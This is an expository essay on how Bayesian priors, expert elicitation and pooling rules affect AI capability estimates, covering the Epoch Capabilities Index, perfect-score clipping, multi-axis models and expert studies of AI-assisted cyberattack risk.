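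When a model has few results, the estimated probability that it is above a threshold depends heavily on how those results are pooled with related evaluations. Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 25% and a model passes 6 of 20 tasks. Under a uniform prior, the probability that its true pass rate is above the threshold is 74%. If the prior is instead based on related evaluations that suggest a pass rate of around 15%, and has the same weight as 20 tasks, the probability falls to 33%.

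A hierarchical model sets the weight given to related evaluations according to how widely their results vary. A handful of evaluations is too few to estimate this spread well, so the prior for the spread matters a great deal. With four evaluations, even if the true abilities they measure were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the spread would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the observed value. If the observed spread was 0.5 and the new test's standard error was 0.45, the weight on the new test's own result could be anywhere from about 28% to 94%.

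Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that choosing priors gives analysts extra freedom, but consider stating them an advantage because it makes assumptions explicit. They recommend comparing statistical models with information criteria, which estimate how well each model would predict new data. This comparison can reveal that a model pools too much or too little, but it can't show which prior is better when the priors differ only where the likelihood is flat.

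### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index used 41 benchmarks before its Bayesian revision, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its framework comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and its researchers co-wrote with Epoch. The paper uses the index to measure and forecast AI progress, estimate improvements in algorithmic efficiency and detect sudden accelerations.

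Epoch's index uses the two-parameter logistic model, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks and calls each benchmark's discrimination its slope. Two AI models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

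Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points.

A single score is imprecise even on a steep benchmark. If scores near 50% typically miss their expected value by 10 percentage points, one result estimates a model's capability with a standard error of about 1.9 capability points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and 5 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Four shallow benchmarks would reduce the error to 2.5 points at best, even if their difficulties and slopes were known exactly. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, so neighbouring frontier models were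 only 2 points apart.

### What the Bayesian revision changed

In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (4 November 2026), Álvarez and Barry announced a new way of fitting the index. They wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

Separate intervals for each model are a poor basis for such comparisons because they don't show how the models' errors are correlated. Before the revision, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.67, with a 90% interval from 140.92 to 143.72, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.63, with an interval from 142.62 to 147.29. Although the intervals overlap, the probability that Gemini is ahead would be about 88% if the errors were independent and roughly normal. It would be about 94% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both estimates depended on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties.

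The Bayesian version produces thousands of draws from the posterior, each with a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Analysts can calculate the share of draws in which one model is above another, which accounts for the correlation between the two models' estimates. Epoch reports the average of each model's draws and a 90% credible interval. Because it rescales every draw to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval is relative to them.

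Epoch's likelihood is a beta distribution, which describes values between 0 and 1. The distribution's average is the expected score from the logistic equation, and its standard deviation is

standard deviation = 2σ × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Here σ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The noise shrinks towards zero as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%.

Epoch sets the priors on a raw scale, before converting the results to index points:

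| Quantity | Prior | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and difficulty | Uniform from −50 to 50 | Hardly any plausible value is excluded |
| Slope | Lognormal, with its spread learned from the data | Benchmarks with few scores borrow from the others |
| Noise, σ | Lognormal, with its median and spread learned from the data | Typical noise is around 0.1 unless the data disagree |

The typical slope on the raw scale is 1. If the typical benchmark is between WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the uniform prior for capability is roughly 480 to 1,250 index points wide. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so this prior barely constrains the estimate of a new model's capability. Epoch also makes no assumption about how capability depends on training compute, release date or developer.

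The prior on a benchmark's slope matters more when the benchmark has few scores. At Epoch's central value for the spread of slopes, the prior puts 95% of them within a factor of about 2.7 of the typical slope. The estimated slope of a benchmark with few scores will therefore tend to be close to the typical one, even if the benchmark is much better or worse than others at separating models.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. This excludes many cases in which the likelihood is so flat that the capability estimate would depend on other assumptions. But if a new model scores above 90% on nearly every benchmark, Epoch can't add it to the index until it has results on harder ones. The index can therefore keep covering new models after individual benchmarks saturate only if harder benchmarks continue to become available.

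The result also depends on which scores are available. Developers may publish scores from the benchmarks on which their models do best, and the likelihood does not adjust for this. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the index overstates their models' capabilities.

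The *Methodology* page gives every prior in full but reports no results under other priors. The wide prior for capability probably matters little for a model with many scores between 0.1 and 0.9, but perfect scores are a more serious concern.

### Perfect scores in the index

The beta distribution doesn't allow a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes these scores to 0.001 and 0.999. The upper value determines how much capability a perfect score implies. Thirteen days after the announcement, Tim H (2026) raised this issue in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

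For one perfect score on a benchmark with noise of 0.1, the best-supported capability depends on the replacement value as follows:

| Value that replaces 1 | Best-supported expected score | Points above difficulty (slope 0.21) | Points above difficulty (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97.4% | 17 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 98.8% | 21 | 55 |
| 0.9999 | 99.3% | 23 | 61 |

On the shallow benchmark, changing the replacement value from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the best-supported capability by 10 points, equivalent to more than eight months of progress at the frontier. The effect on a model's published value would be smaller because its other scores also count, but the data give no reason to prefer one replacement value to another.

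Clipping also changes the shape of the likelihood. When an AI model passes every task in an ordinary pass-fail test, the likelihood keeps rising with ability, but in the beta model it peaks and then falls, because an AI model with an expected score of almost 1 should score above 0.999. In the example, a perfect score is about 14 times as probable for an AI model with an expected score of 98.8% as for one at 99.97%. A perfect score therefore becomes evidence against very high capability. When Epoch fits the whole index, a shallower slope or more noise could explain the score instead, so the distortion may spread to the benchmark's parameters.

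The assumption about noise also affects capability estimates from scores that are high but not perfect. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post that uses a simplified version of the index, estimates capability from a single score on the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. A score of 50% gives a capability of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4. The post assumes that the noise is the same at every score and divides it by the steepness of the curve. If the noise shrank near 100%, as in Epoch's model, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points. Analysts could therefore report a much more precise estimate from the same score by changing only the noise model.

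### A model with four abilities

A single number can't describe test-takers with different strengths. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and score near chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. AI models also differ from one another in this way. On Epoch AI's separate scales for each subject, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

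*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It also includes nine human tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)))

where each θ is an ability, each w is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, d is its difficulty and g is the score expected from guessing. The likelihood uses beta noise, as in Epoch's version. The authors named the resulting axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering, according to the benchmarks most closely aligned with each.

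The data are very sparse for such a flexible model. Only 6% of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many different values of the abilities and benchmark weights fit those scores equally well, so the model also uses two kinds of prior information.

One prior puts human tiers in a strict order. For example, a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. This prior doesn't specify how large the gaps between tiers are. A second prior is a soft expectation that each release in a model family improves on the previous one, with a larger expected gain after a longer interval. The data can overrule this expectation if a release is worse.

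The authors compared repeated runs of the fitting software with and without this information:

| Model | Result of repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Four axes, no ordering information | Two different sets of axes |
| Four axes, human ordering | Two solutions that disagree about the axes |
| Four axes, human ordering and model families | One set of axes, but two placements of the human tiers |
| Three axes, all ordering information | Two solutions |

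In the final version, six of the ten runs produced one placement of the human tiers and four produced another, and both fit the scores equally well. On average, the four-run solution puts the human tiers 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence than the six-run solution. It also moves 18 older or smaller AI models on the agentic axis.

When runs stay in whichever solution they reach first, the split between solutions depends partly on where the software started, so it doesn't mean the first solution has a probability of 60%. Comparing the solutions' probabilities would require a method that moves freely between them or calculates the total posterior probability around each.

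The choice of solution affects how models compare with people. In the six-run solution, frontier models are probably above the average person in fluid intelligence and are projected to reach the domain expert tier by spring 2027. In the four-run solution, they are still below the average person. The frontier models' positions hardly change between the solutions, so the disagreement comes from where each solution places the human tiers.

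The prior matters even more on the legacy axis. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely have no results from frontier models, and most of the older models already score around 0.9 on them. The positions of recent models therefore come largely from the assumption that each release improves on the last. The paper's forecasts exclude this axis.

Assuming improvement is reasonable when estimating a new model's ability from few scores, but it is awkward when measuring progress, because part of the measured trend may come from the prior. The analysis reduces this problem by using mainly models whose abilities the data determine well. But it also includes selected frontier releases that don't meet that standard, and these could affect the latest part of the trend.

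*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tests its priors more openly than the other work here. Adding the ordering information improved predictions of held-out scores by 107 ± 18 on a logarithmic scale, counting only the results for which the comparison was reliable. This supports the ordering information as a whole, but doesn't show how strong the expected improvement should be or which of the two solutions is right.

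### Scores near chance and at the top of the scale

Multiple-choice tests have a floor as well as a ceiling. With four options, a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right, so the logistic model needs a guessing term:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This matters for tests of hazardous knowledge. WMDP, for example, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help people make weapons. Near 25%, small changes in score lead to very large changes in the maximum-likelihood estimate:

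| Score | Estimated ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|
| 25% or lower | No finite estimate |
| 26% | −4.30 |
| 28% | −3.18 |
| 30% | −2.64 |
| 60% | −0.13 |
| 62% | −0.03 |

A fall from 28% to 26% appears to show the same loss of ability as a fall from 62% to 43%. But on a test of 200 questions, a score near 26% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the fall from 28% to 26% could easily be chance. A model whose ability is 3 units below the questions' difficulty should score 28.6% on average, but about 15% of the time it would score 25% or lower and receive no finite estimate of its ability.

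The skilled generalist tier in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. The score is good evidence that this group knows little of the material, but we can't tell from it how little. The ordering prior doesn't help much, because it only requires the group to be no better than the domain experts, who scored 81.2%.

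The difference between very low and extremely low ability rarely matters to a developer deciding about safeguards if both are far below the threshold. It matters more when evaluators try to measure how much hazardous knowledge a developer has removed from a model. Once the model's score is close to 25%, they can't tell from the test whether a little useful knowledge remains.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates each question on how much it demands of several abilities. Its question set has no question above level 5, so any estimate of ability above that level depends on the assumed curve or prior.

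## Obtaining a prior from experts and earlier models

When test results cannot separate two levels, evaluators can turn to other evidence, mainly expert judgement and the record of earlier models. Statisticians use the term "prior elicitation" for turning expert judgement into a probability distribution. (AI evaluators also use "elicitation" to mean trying to draw out a model's best performance.) O'Hagan (2018) accepts that such judgements are subjective but argues that they should still be made as carefully and scientifically as possible. In practice this means following a fixed procedure, because the choice of experts, the wording of the question and the rule for combining answers can each shift the prior more than a 20-task test would.

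### From a judgement to a distribution

Evaluators first choose the experts. For a hazard level, they need people who understand both AI models and the hazard, and few people do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues suspect that the shortage is worse in biology than in cybersecurity (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI, 2025).

Each level must be defined precisely enough that every expert answers the same question. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a model that can solve a given task. Some participants wondered whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several, and the experts answered under slightly different assumptions. The later methodology paper requires the model to succeed more than nine times out of ten.

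Few experts could say what ability a model has on a logistic scale. *elicito* (2025), which presents software for prior elicitation, distinguishes structural methods, which ask about a statistical model's parameters, from predictive methods, which ask about results that people can observe. Predictive questions are usually easier to answer, but, like the evaluations, they can fail to tell neighbouring levels apart. In the four-level example, two experts with opposite views on levels 2 and 3 would predict almost the same average score. Evaluators therefore have to ask about a result that would differ between the levels, even if nobody can yet run the test that would produce it.

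Suppose the developer is designing harder tasks, of which a model at level 2 would pass about 20% and one at level 3 about 60%. The developer puts the threshold at 40%. An expert thinks the new model's pass rate is equally likely to be above or below 31%. She sees a one-in-four chance that it is below 19% (the lower quartile) and a one-in-four chance that it is above 45% (the upper quartile). The evaluators then look for a smooth distribution with these quartiles. Beta(2, 4), the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 4, fits almost exactly and gives a 34% probability that the model is above the threshold.

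Next, the evaluators tell the expert what the fitted distribution implies beyond her answers, for example a 9% chance that the pass rate is above 60%. If she finds that too high, she revises her quartiles and the evaluators refit the distribution. They can also tell her how much weight her judgement will have. The two parameters of a beta distribution act like earlier passes and failures, so Beta(2, 4) counts for about as much as six tasks. If the model later passed 6 of 10 harder tasks, the distribution would become Beta(8, 8) and its average would rise from 33% to 50%. If the expert thinks her judgement should count for far more than six tasks, she has probably set her quartiles too far apart.

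### SHELF, Delphi and IDEA

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, mainly for groups, to draw on the range of knowledge in a field. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how a meeting runs. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and lets them practise on a toy problem. The experts then declare any vested interests and describe the evidence they are using. Each privately gives a minimum and maximum, then a median, then quartiles. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of.

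After the facilitator has fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, the group discusses the differences and tries to settle on one distribution. In SHELF, the facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all their evidence. This lets experts keep their own differing views and makes it easier for them to set aside a personal stake in an answer, but they still have to agree on what the observer would believe.

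The older Delphi method keeps the experts apart and often anonymous. They give estimates, see the others' answers and revise their own. This reduces the influence of senior or forceful participants, but without a conversation it is harder to notice when two experts have understood a question differently.

IDEA, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", is a compromise that works well online. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and then give a second, private estimate. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically, without requiring consensus. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting them choose that confidence is supposed to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for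 a 90% range often make it too narrow.

### Two ways to combine three answers

Suppose that three experts give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 that a model is at level 3 or above. The simplest rule, the linear pool, averages them:

(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.33

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) traces opinion pools of this kind back to Francis Galton. The other common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1:9, 1:4 and 7:3, so

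pooled odds = (1/9 × 1/4 × 7/3)^(1/3) = 0.40

which is a probability of 0.29. A developer that added safeguards at a probability of 30% would do so under the first rule but not the second.

The average is the right answer if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. It preserves the influence of a minority view, since the expert who said 0.7 contributes more than two thirds of the total. But the result depends on whether the evaluators average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a new test favours level 3 or above by 10 to 1. Averaging first gives 0.83, while updating each expert's probability first gives 0.73. The geometric rule gives 0.80 in either order. With 11 passes in 20, where the likelihood ratio is only 1.10, the order changes the average by less than one percentage point.

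The geometric rule is much more sensitive than the average to extreme confidence. If the first expert had said 0.001 instead of 0.1, the average would fall only from 0.33 to 0.30, while the geometric pool would fall from 0.29 to 0.08. If any expert said zero, the geometric pool would be zero regardless of the other estimates. For hazard levels, this seems to me a strong reason to prefer the average, because under the geometric rule one overconfident person could remove a dangerous level from consideration.

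Williams and colleagues point out that when experts give whole distributions that barely overlap, the geometric version (the log-linear pool) can also put most of the probability in the gap between them, on values that nobody considered likely. Averaging the experts' quantiles has a similar effect. If one expert expects 2 to 4 passes and another expects 16 to 18, the averaged range is 9 to 11, whereas the linear pool keeps two separate peaks.

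Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging the experts' full distributions and then taking the median improved predictions by 29% compared with an equally weighted average of the experts' medians.

Any single pooled number also hides how much the experts disagree. The average would be the same if all three had said 0.33, but there would then be less reason to look for a further test that could show who was right.

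### Weighting experts by their performance

Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. It scores each expert on calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match what happened, and on informativeness, meaning how narrow the distributions are. The weight is proportional to

calibration × informativeness

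and is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

The calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test. Experts usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, so the true answer should fall outside the 5%–95% range on about two of 20 seed questions. An expert with two such misses, one on each side, gets a score of 1 if the other 18 true answers are split evenly around the median. With six misses, spread as evenly, the score is 0.10, and with ten it is 0.0001. If these three experts are equally informative and no cut-off applies, the best one gets 90% of the weight and the second nearly all the rest.

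Such unequal weights can determine the prior. If the expert who said 0.7 had two misses, the one who said 0.2 had six and the one who said 0.1 had ten, the weighted average would be 0.65. If the experts who said 0.7 and 0.1 swapped numbers of misses, it would be 0.11.

The evidence below that performance weights beat equal weights comes from in-sample comparisons, which use the same seed questions that set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights won in 44 of 45 cases examined by Cooke and Goossens, and *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found the same in all but 1 of 33 later studies. In the 45 cases, the winner was also the method with the highest product of calibration and informativeness, which is what Cooke's weights use. Out-of-sample tests are rarely possible because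 the answers to the questions that matter often never become known.

Independent comparisons are less favourable to performance weights. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen, who found that performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weights, and Lin and Cheng, who found little difference. Williams and colleagues also compared methods on an elicitation for a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. Equal weights, Cooke's weights and SHELF all beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This is only modest evidence for SHELF because it comes from one elicitation in one field.

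Part of the difficulty is that there are few seed questions. In a reply to Clemen, Cooke wrote that when there are ten, removing a single question often changes the combined distribution's calibration score by a factor of 2 or 3. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The answers to seed questions can also share a cause. If something unexpected affects all of them, every expert misses many in the same direction. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual score then underrates good experts. In simulations, the score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

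Seed questions about AI would be especially prone to this. The obvious ones ask about recent models' scores on various benchmarks, and if AI progressed faster than expected that year, the answers would all be surprisingly high. Adding more questions of the same kind would not solve the problem. Calleo calculates that, in Cooke's usual format, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

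Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes the method as the best known of its kind, but fairly demanding. Hemming shows how to add the Classical Model's weights to the IDEA protocol, so organisers can collect answers to seed questions and compare the resulting weights with equal weights. Equal weights seem the safer default for AI capability levels, where independent seed questions are scarce.

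### Expert studies of AI risk

The 2025 workshop by Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to connect results on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, with the risk of real attacks. The experts considered a criminal group that tries to create and deploy malware against a large company, and were told that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI. For each of five Cybench tasks, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The fastest human team on each task had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours.

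The organisers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. The organisers excluded two of the seven who finished because they had misunderstood the question. The other five worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per task. The table shows the average of each group's revised estimates for the first four tasks, including those from the two who left early.

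| Fastest human time for the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B replied that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles. For the 244-minute task, discussion narrowed group A's estimates from 40–60% to 55–60%, and group B's from 32–35% to 33%. Members of each group nearly agreed by the end, but the two groups were 25 percentage points apart. Someone who had run only one group could easily have mistaken its consensus for precision. The average and the geometric rule both give 48% for all five experts, so the choice of pooling rule hardly matters here.

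Group A's average risk estimate also fell from the 42-minute task to the 123-minute task, even among the three members who answered both. It should not have fallen, because a model whose hardest task is the 123-minute one should be at least as capable as a model whose hardest task is the 42-minute one. One of the three wrote that the harder task was more tedious and needed less creativity. The experts were apparently judging how useful the task itself was to an attacker, as well as the level of capability it represented.

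In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the SaferAI methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack and ran a longer expert study on one of them, ransomware against smaller companies. They approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. The experts gave two rounds of estimates in their own time, with an online discussion in between. The attack had ten risk factors, including the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage. With five capability levels for each factor, an expert had to give up to 50 estimates per round.

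To combine these, the researchers fitted a distribution to each estimate and simulated the attack many times. In each simulation, they drew all the factors from one randomly chosen expert. This method, an equally weighted linear pool of whole scenarios, preserves the connections between an expert's answers. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 90% chance of success each and another gives both 10%. Sampling one expert at a time gives an average chance of 41% that both steps succeed. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 25%, which is too low if one of the experts is right about both steps.

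Experts far from the consensus did not reliably give wider uncertainty ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the consensus and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave identical answers at every capability level.

The researchers also had a language model play five security experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. Simulated experts are easy to consult, but five versions of one language model rely on largely the same sources, so they can't count as five independent opinions.

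*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) puts a prior on the share of attacks that a company's security controls stop. The model fits a distribution to each respondent's median and 90th percentile, then pools the distributions with and without weights for self-rated expertise. Shaffer and Voicu acknowledge that doing arithmetic with the expertise ratings is not strictly valid. The eight respondents are illustrative, so they show how the method works but not how accurate it is.

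They then update their prior with data by the same rule as Beta(2, 4) above. They keep the experts' view partly because company logs omit undetected attacks. A control that stops 70% of attacks and fails to detect the rest would appear almost perfect in its own logs. Evaluators have a similar reason to use experts' judgement when a test may have failed to draw out what a model can do.

None of these studies elicits a prior on the capability level itself. The two SaferAI studies take the level as given and elicit estimates of the resulting risk, and Shaffer and Voicu ask about defences. The calculation in the December report can use such a prior. It starts from the hardest benchmark task a model can solve, which the user can enter as a known result or as probabilities for several possible results. But the published scenarios use fixed levels, one for the best models of the time and one for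 a model that solves every task.

A full estimate needs both parts:

risk = sum over levels of P(level) × risk at that level

In the workshop, the average estimated chance of success was 35% at the 123-minute level and 48% at the 244-minute level. If evaluators thought a model had a 70% chance of being at the lower level and a 30% chance of being at the higher one, their combined estimate would be 39%. Knowing the level for certain would change this estimate by at most nine points, much less than the 25-point gap between the two groups at the 244-minute level. In that case, evaluators would learn more by studying how the level affects attackers' chance of success than by measuring the level more precisely.

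### Priors from earlier models

A model's predecessor is often the best starting point. Suppose the developer gave the previous model a 75% probability of being at level 2 and 25% of being at level 3. If about a fifth of past releases moved from level 2 to level 3, and none moved down, the prior for level 3 is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40

Using the predecessor's posterior unchanged would give 25%, which assumes no progress. If the predecessor's test could not separate the levels either, that 25% was probably close to someone's original guess. After several releases, that guess can be mistaken for accumulated evidence unless the developer notes how much of each figure came from data.

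Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, offers another kind of prior. A developer can fit a line to earlier models:

expected ability = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Suppose ten times the compute has typically raised ability by 1 unit, with individual models falling about 0.4 units from the trend line. If the predecessor was on the line at an ability of 0 and the new model used three times the compute, its expected ability is 0.48, with a 95% range from about −0.3 to 1.3. This range includes both middle levels, but the distribution is about 1.5 times as high at level 3 as at level 2, so even this vague prediction is stronger evidence than 11 passes in 20.

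The calculation assumes that the new model turns compute into ability as efficiently as the old ones did, which may be false if training methods have improved. General ability may also predict a particular dangerous skill poorly. Outsiders often cannot do the calculation because developers do not have to publish how much compute they used.

A trend across earlier releases predicts a new model's capability from its release date, which is public. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains 14 index points a year, so a gap of 2 points between neighbouring models amounts to about seven weeks of progress. If releases typically miss the trend by 3 points, evaluators can't use it to tell which of two such neighbours a new model will resemble. The trend also gives too little probability to sudden jumps, which evaluators can allow for by mixing in a second prior. If the trend gives a 5% chance of crossing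 a threshold, and evaluators see a 10% chance that a new training method makes the trend irrelevant and raises that chance to 50%, the combined prior is 9.5%.

The predecessor's result is also one of the points used to fit the compute and time trends, so treating all three as independent evidence would count the same models more than once. A single statistical model that includes release date, compute and model family avoids this if there are enough releases to fit it.

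### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting is most direct when experts have already seen the results. In the earlier example, a model passed four of five tasks and the likelihood ratio was about 14. An expert who started at 25% should end at 83%. If she has seen the score, she may give 83% as her "prior", and evaluators who apply the same results again will get 99%. With 11 passes in 20, double counting would matter much less, raising the answer from 27% to 29%. But an expert who knows that the maximum-likelihood estimate has just crossed the threshold might give that fact far too much weight.

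Recording the prior before the test is safest. If that is no longer possible, evaluators can ask experts for their probability given all the evidence and skip the Bayesian update.

Estimates from experts who rely on the same sources are harder to combine, because neither pooling rule accounts for the overlap. Suppose the three experts who gave 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 all started at 0.25 and then each saw independent evidence. Combining that evidence gives 0.37, higher than either pool. If they had started at 0.5, the same three answers would imply 0.06. If all three had read the same company report and interpreted it differently, there would be only one piece of evidence. Evaluators therefore need to ask what each expert knew and what they believed before learning it. By the formula for repeated attempts, nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as about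 1.8 independent ones.

Overlaps between studies matter for the same reason. Three participants in the 2025 workshop co-wrote the December cybersecurity report, and one of the workshop paper's authors took part as an expert. This is understandable in a small field, but agreement between the two studies would be weaker evidence than agreement between studies with no people in common.

Anchoring can bias experts in the same direction even when they answer independently. In the workshop, everyone saw the 25% baseline and then considered the tasks in order of difficulty. Some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. The baseline was also informative, so removing it could make the estimates worse. Organisers could measure the effect of anchoring by showing the tasks to different groups in different orders, or by collecting a first estimate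 before revealing the baseline.

In the SaferAI methodology paper, Murray and colleagues asked a security expert to review twelve baseline probabilities. They had secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but he was a single reviewer, and a false figure about known attacks is probably easier to spot than one about a future AI model.

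### A developer's prior for its own model

A developer's employees usually know most about a new model, including its training compute and results from internal tests. They may also gain from a finding that it is below the threshold. SHELF's declaration of vested interests discloses this conflict of interest but does not remove it, and a prior can be biased even if every number in it is plausible. With the three experts above, leaving out the one who said 0.7 lowers the average from 0.33 to 0.15. The developer could defend that choice by saying the expert works in a different field. It could also lower the prior by choosing the geometric rule, or by choosing seed questions on which the cautious experts happened to do badly.

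A developer can rule out most of these moves by fixing the experts, the definitions and the pooling rule before the evaluation, and having someone outside the company keep the record. Employees can still give an outside panel facts about training without voting on the level. If they do vote, publishing the panel's average with and without the employees' answers would show how much those answers changed it.

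## Checking a prior that the data cannot correct

Even a carefully elicited prior can be wrong. Informative data usually expose the mistake by producing results that the prior made very unlikely, but this doesn't happen when the likelihood is flat. Suppose two evaluators agree that the model in the four-level example is at level 2 or 3, but one has even prior odds and the other has odds of 10 to 1 against level 3. The first gives 11 passes in 20 a probability of 0.168 and the second gives 0.162, so the result favours the first evaluator's prior by only 1.04 to 1. No score from 6 to 14 passes would favour either prior by more than 1.3 to 1.

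Evaluators can still use the statistical model and the existing results to check whether the prior predicts absurd results or contradicts the data, and to measure how much the answer depends on it. To find out whether they divided the probability correctly between levels 2 and 3, they need outside evidence, such as results on harder tasks or a record of how similar judgements turned out.

### Simulating results from the prior

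In a prior predictive check, evaluators draw an ability from the prior, simulate the test results of a model with that ability, and repeat this thousands of times. They then ask whether the simulated results look plausible. The table shows what three normal priors centred on 0 predict for tasks of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Chance of a pass rate below 10% or above 90% | Chance of passing all or none of 20 tasks |
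|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 46% | 28% |
| 10 | 83% | 72% |

A prior on ability with a standard deviation of 10 implies that the model will probably pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, even if the prior was chosen to express ignorance. The pass rate is 90% at an ability of 2.2 and 10% at −2.2, and most of the prior lies outside that range.

Analysts can end up with this prior by default. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 as a template for the constant term in a logistic model. The paper notes that default priors should work well when the data are informative enough to outweigh them, but that no prior suits every case.

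Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks for AI evaluations, although their paper doesn't report the result of one. Their examples mostly use a prior with a standard deviation of 1 for average performance on the logistic scale. That is sensible for a benchmark of medium difficulty, but a model that passes 98% of a saturated benchmark is 3.9 standard deviations above the centre of this prior.

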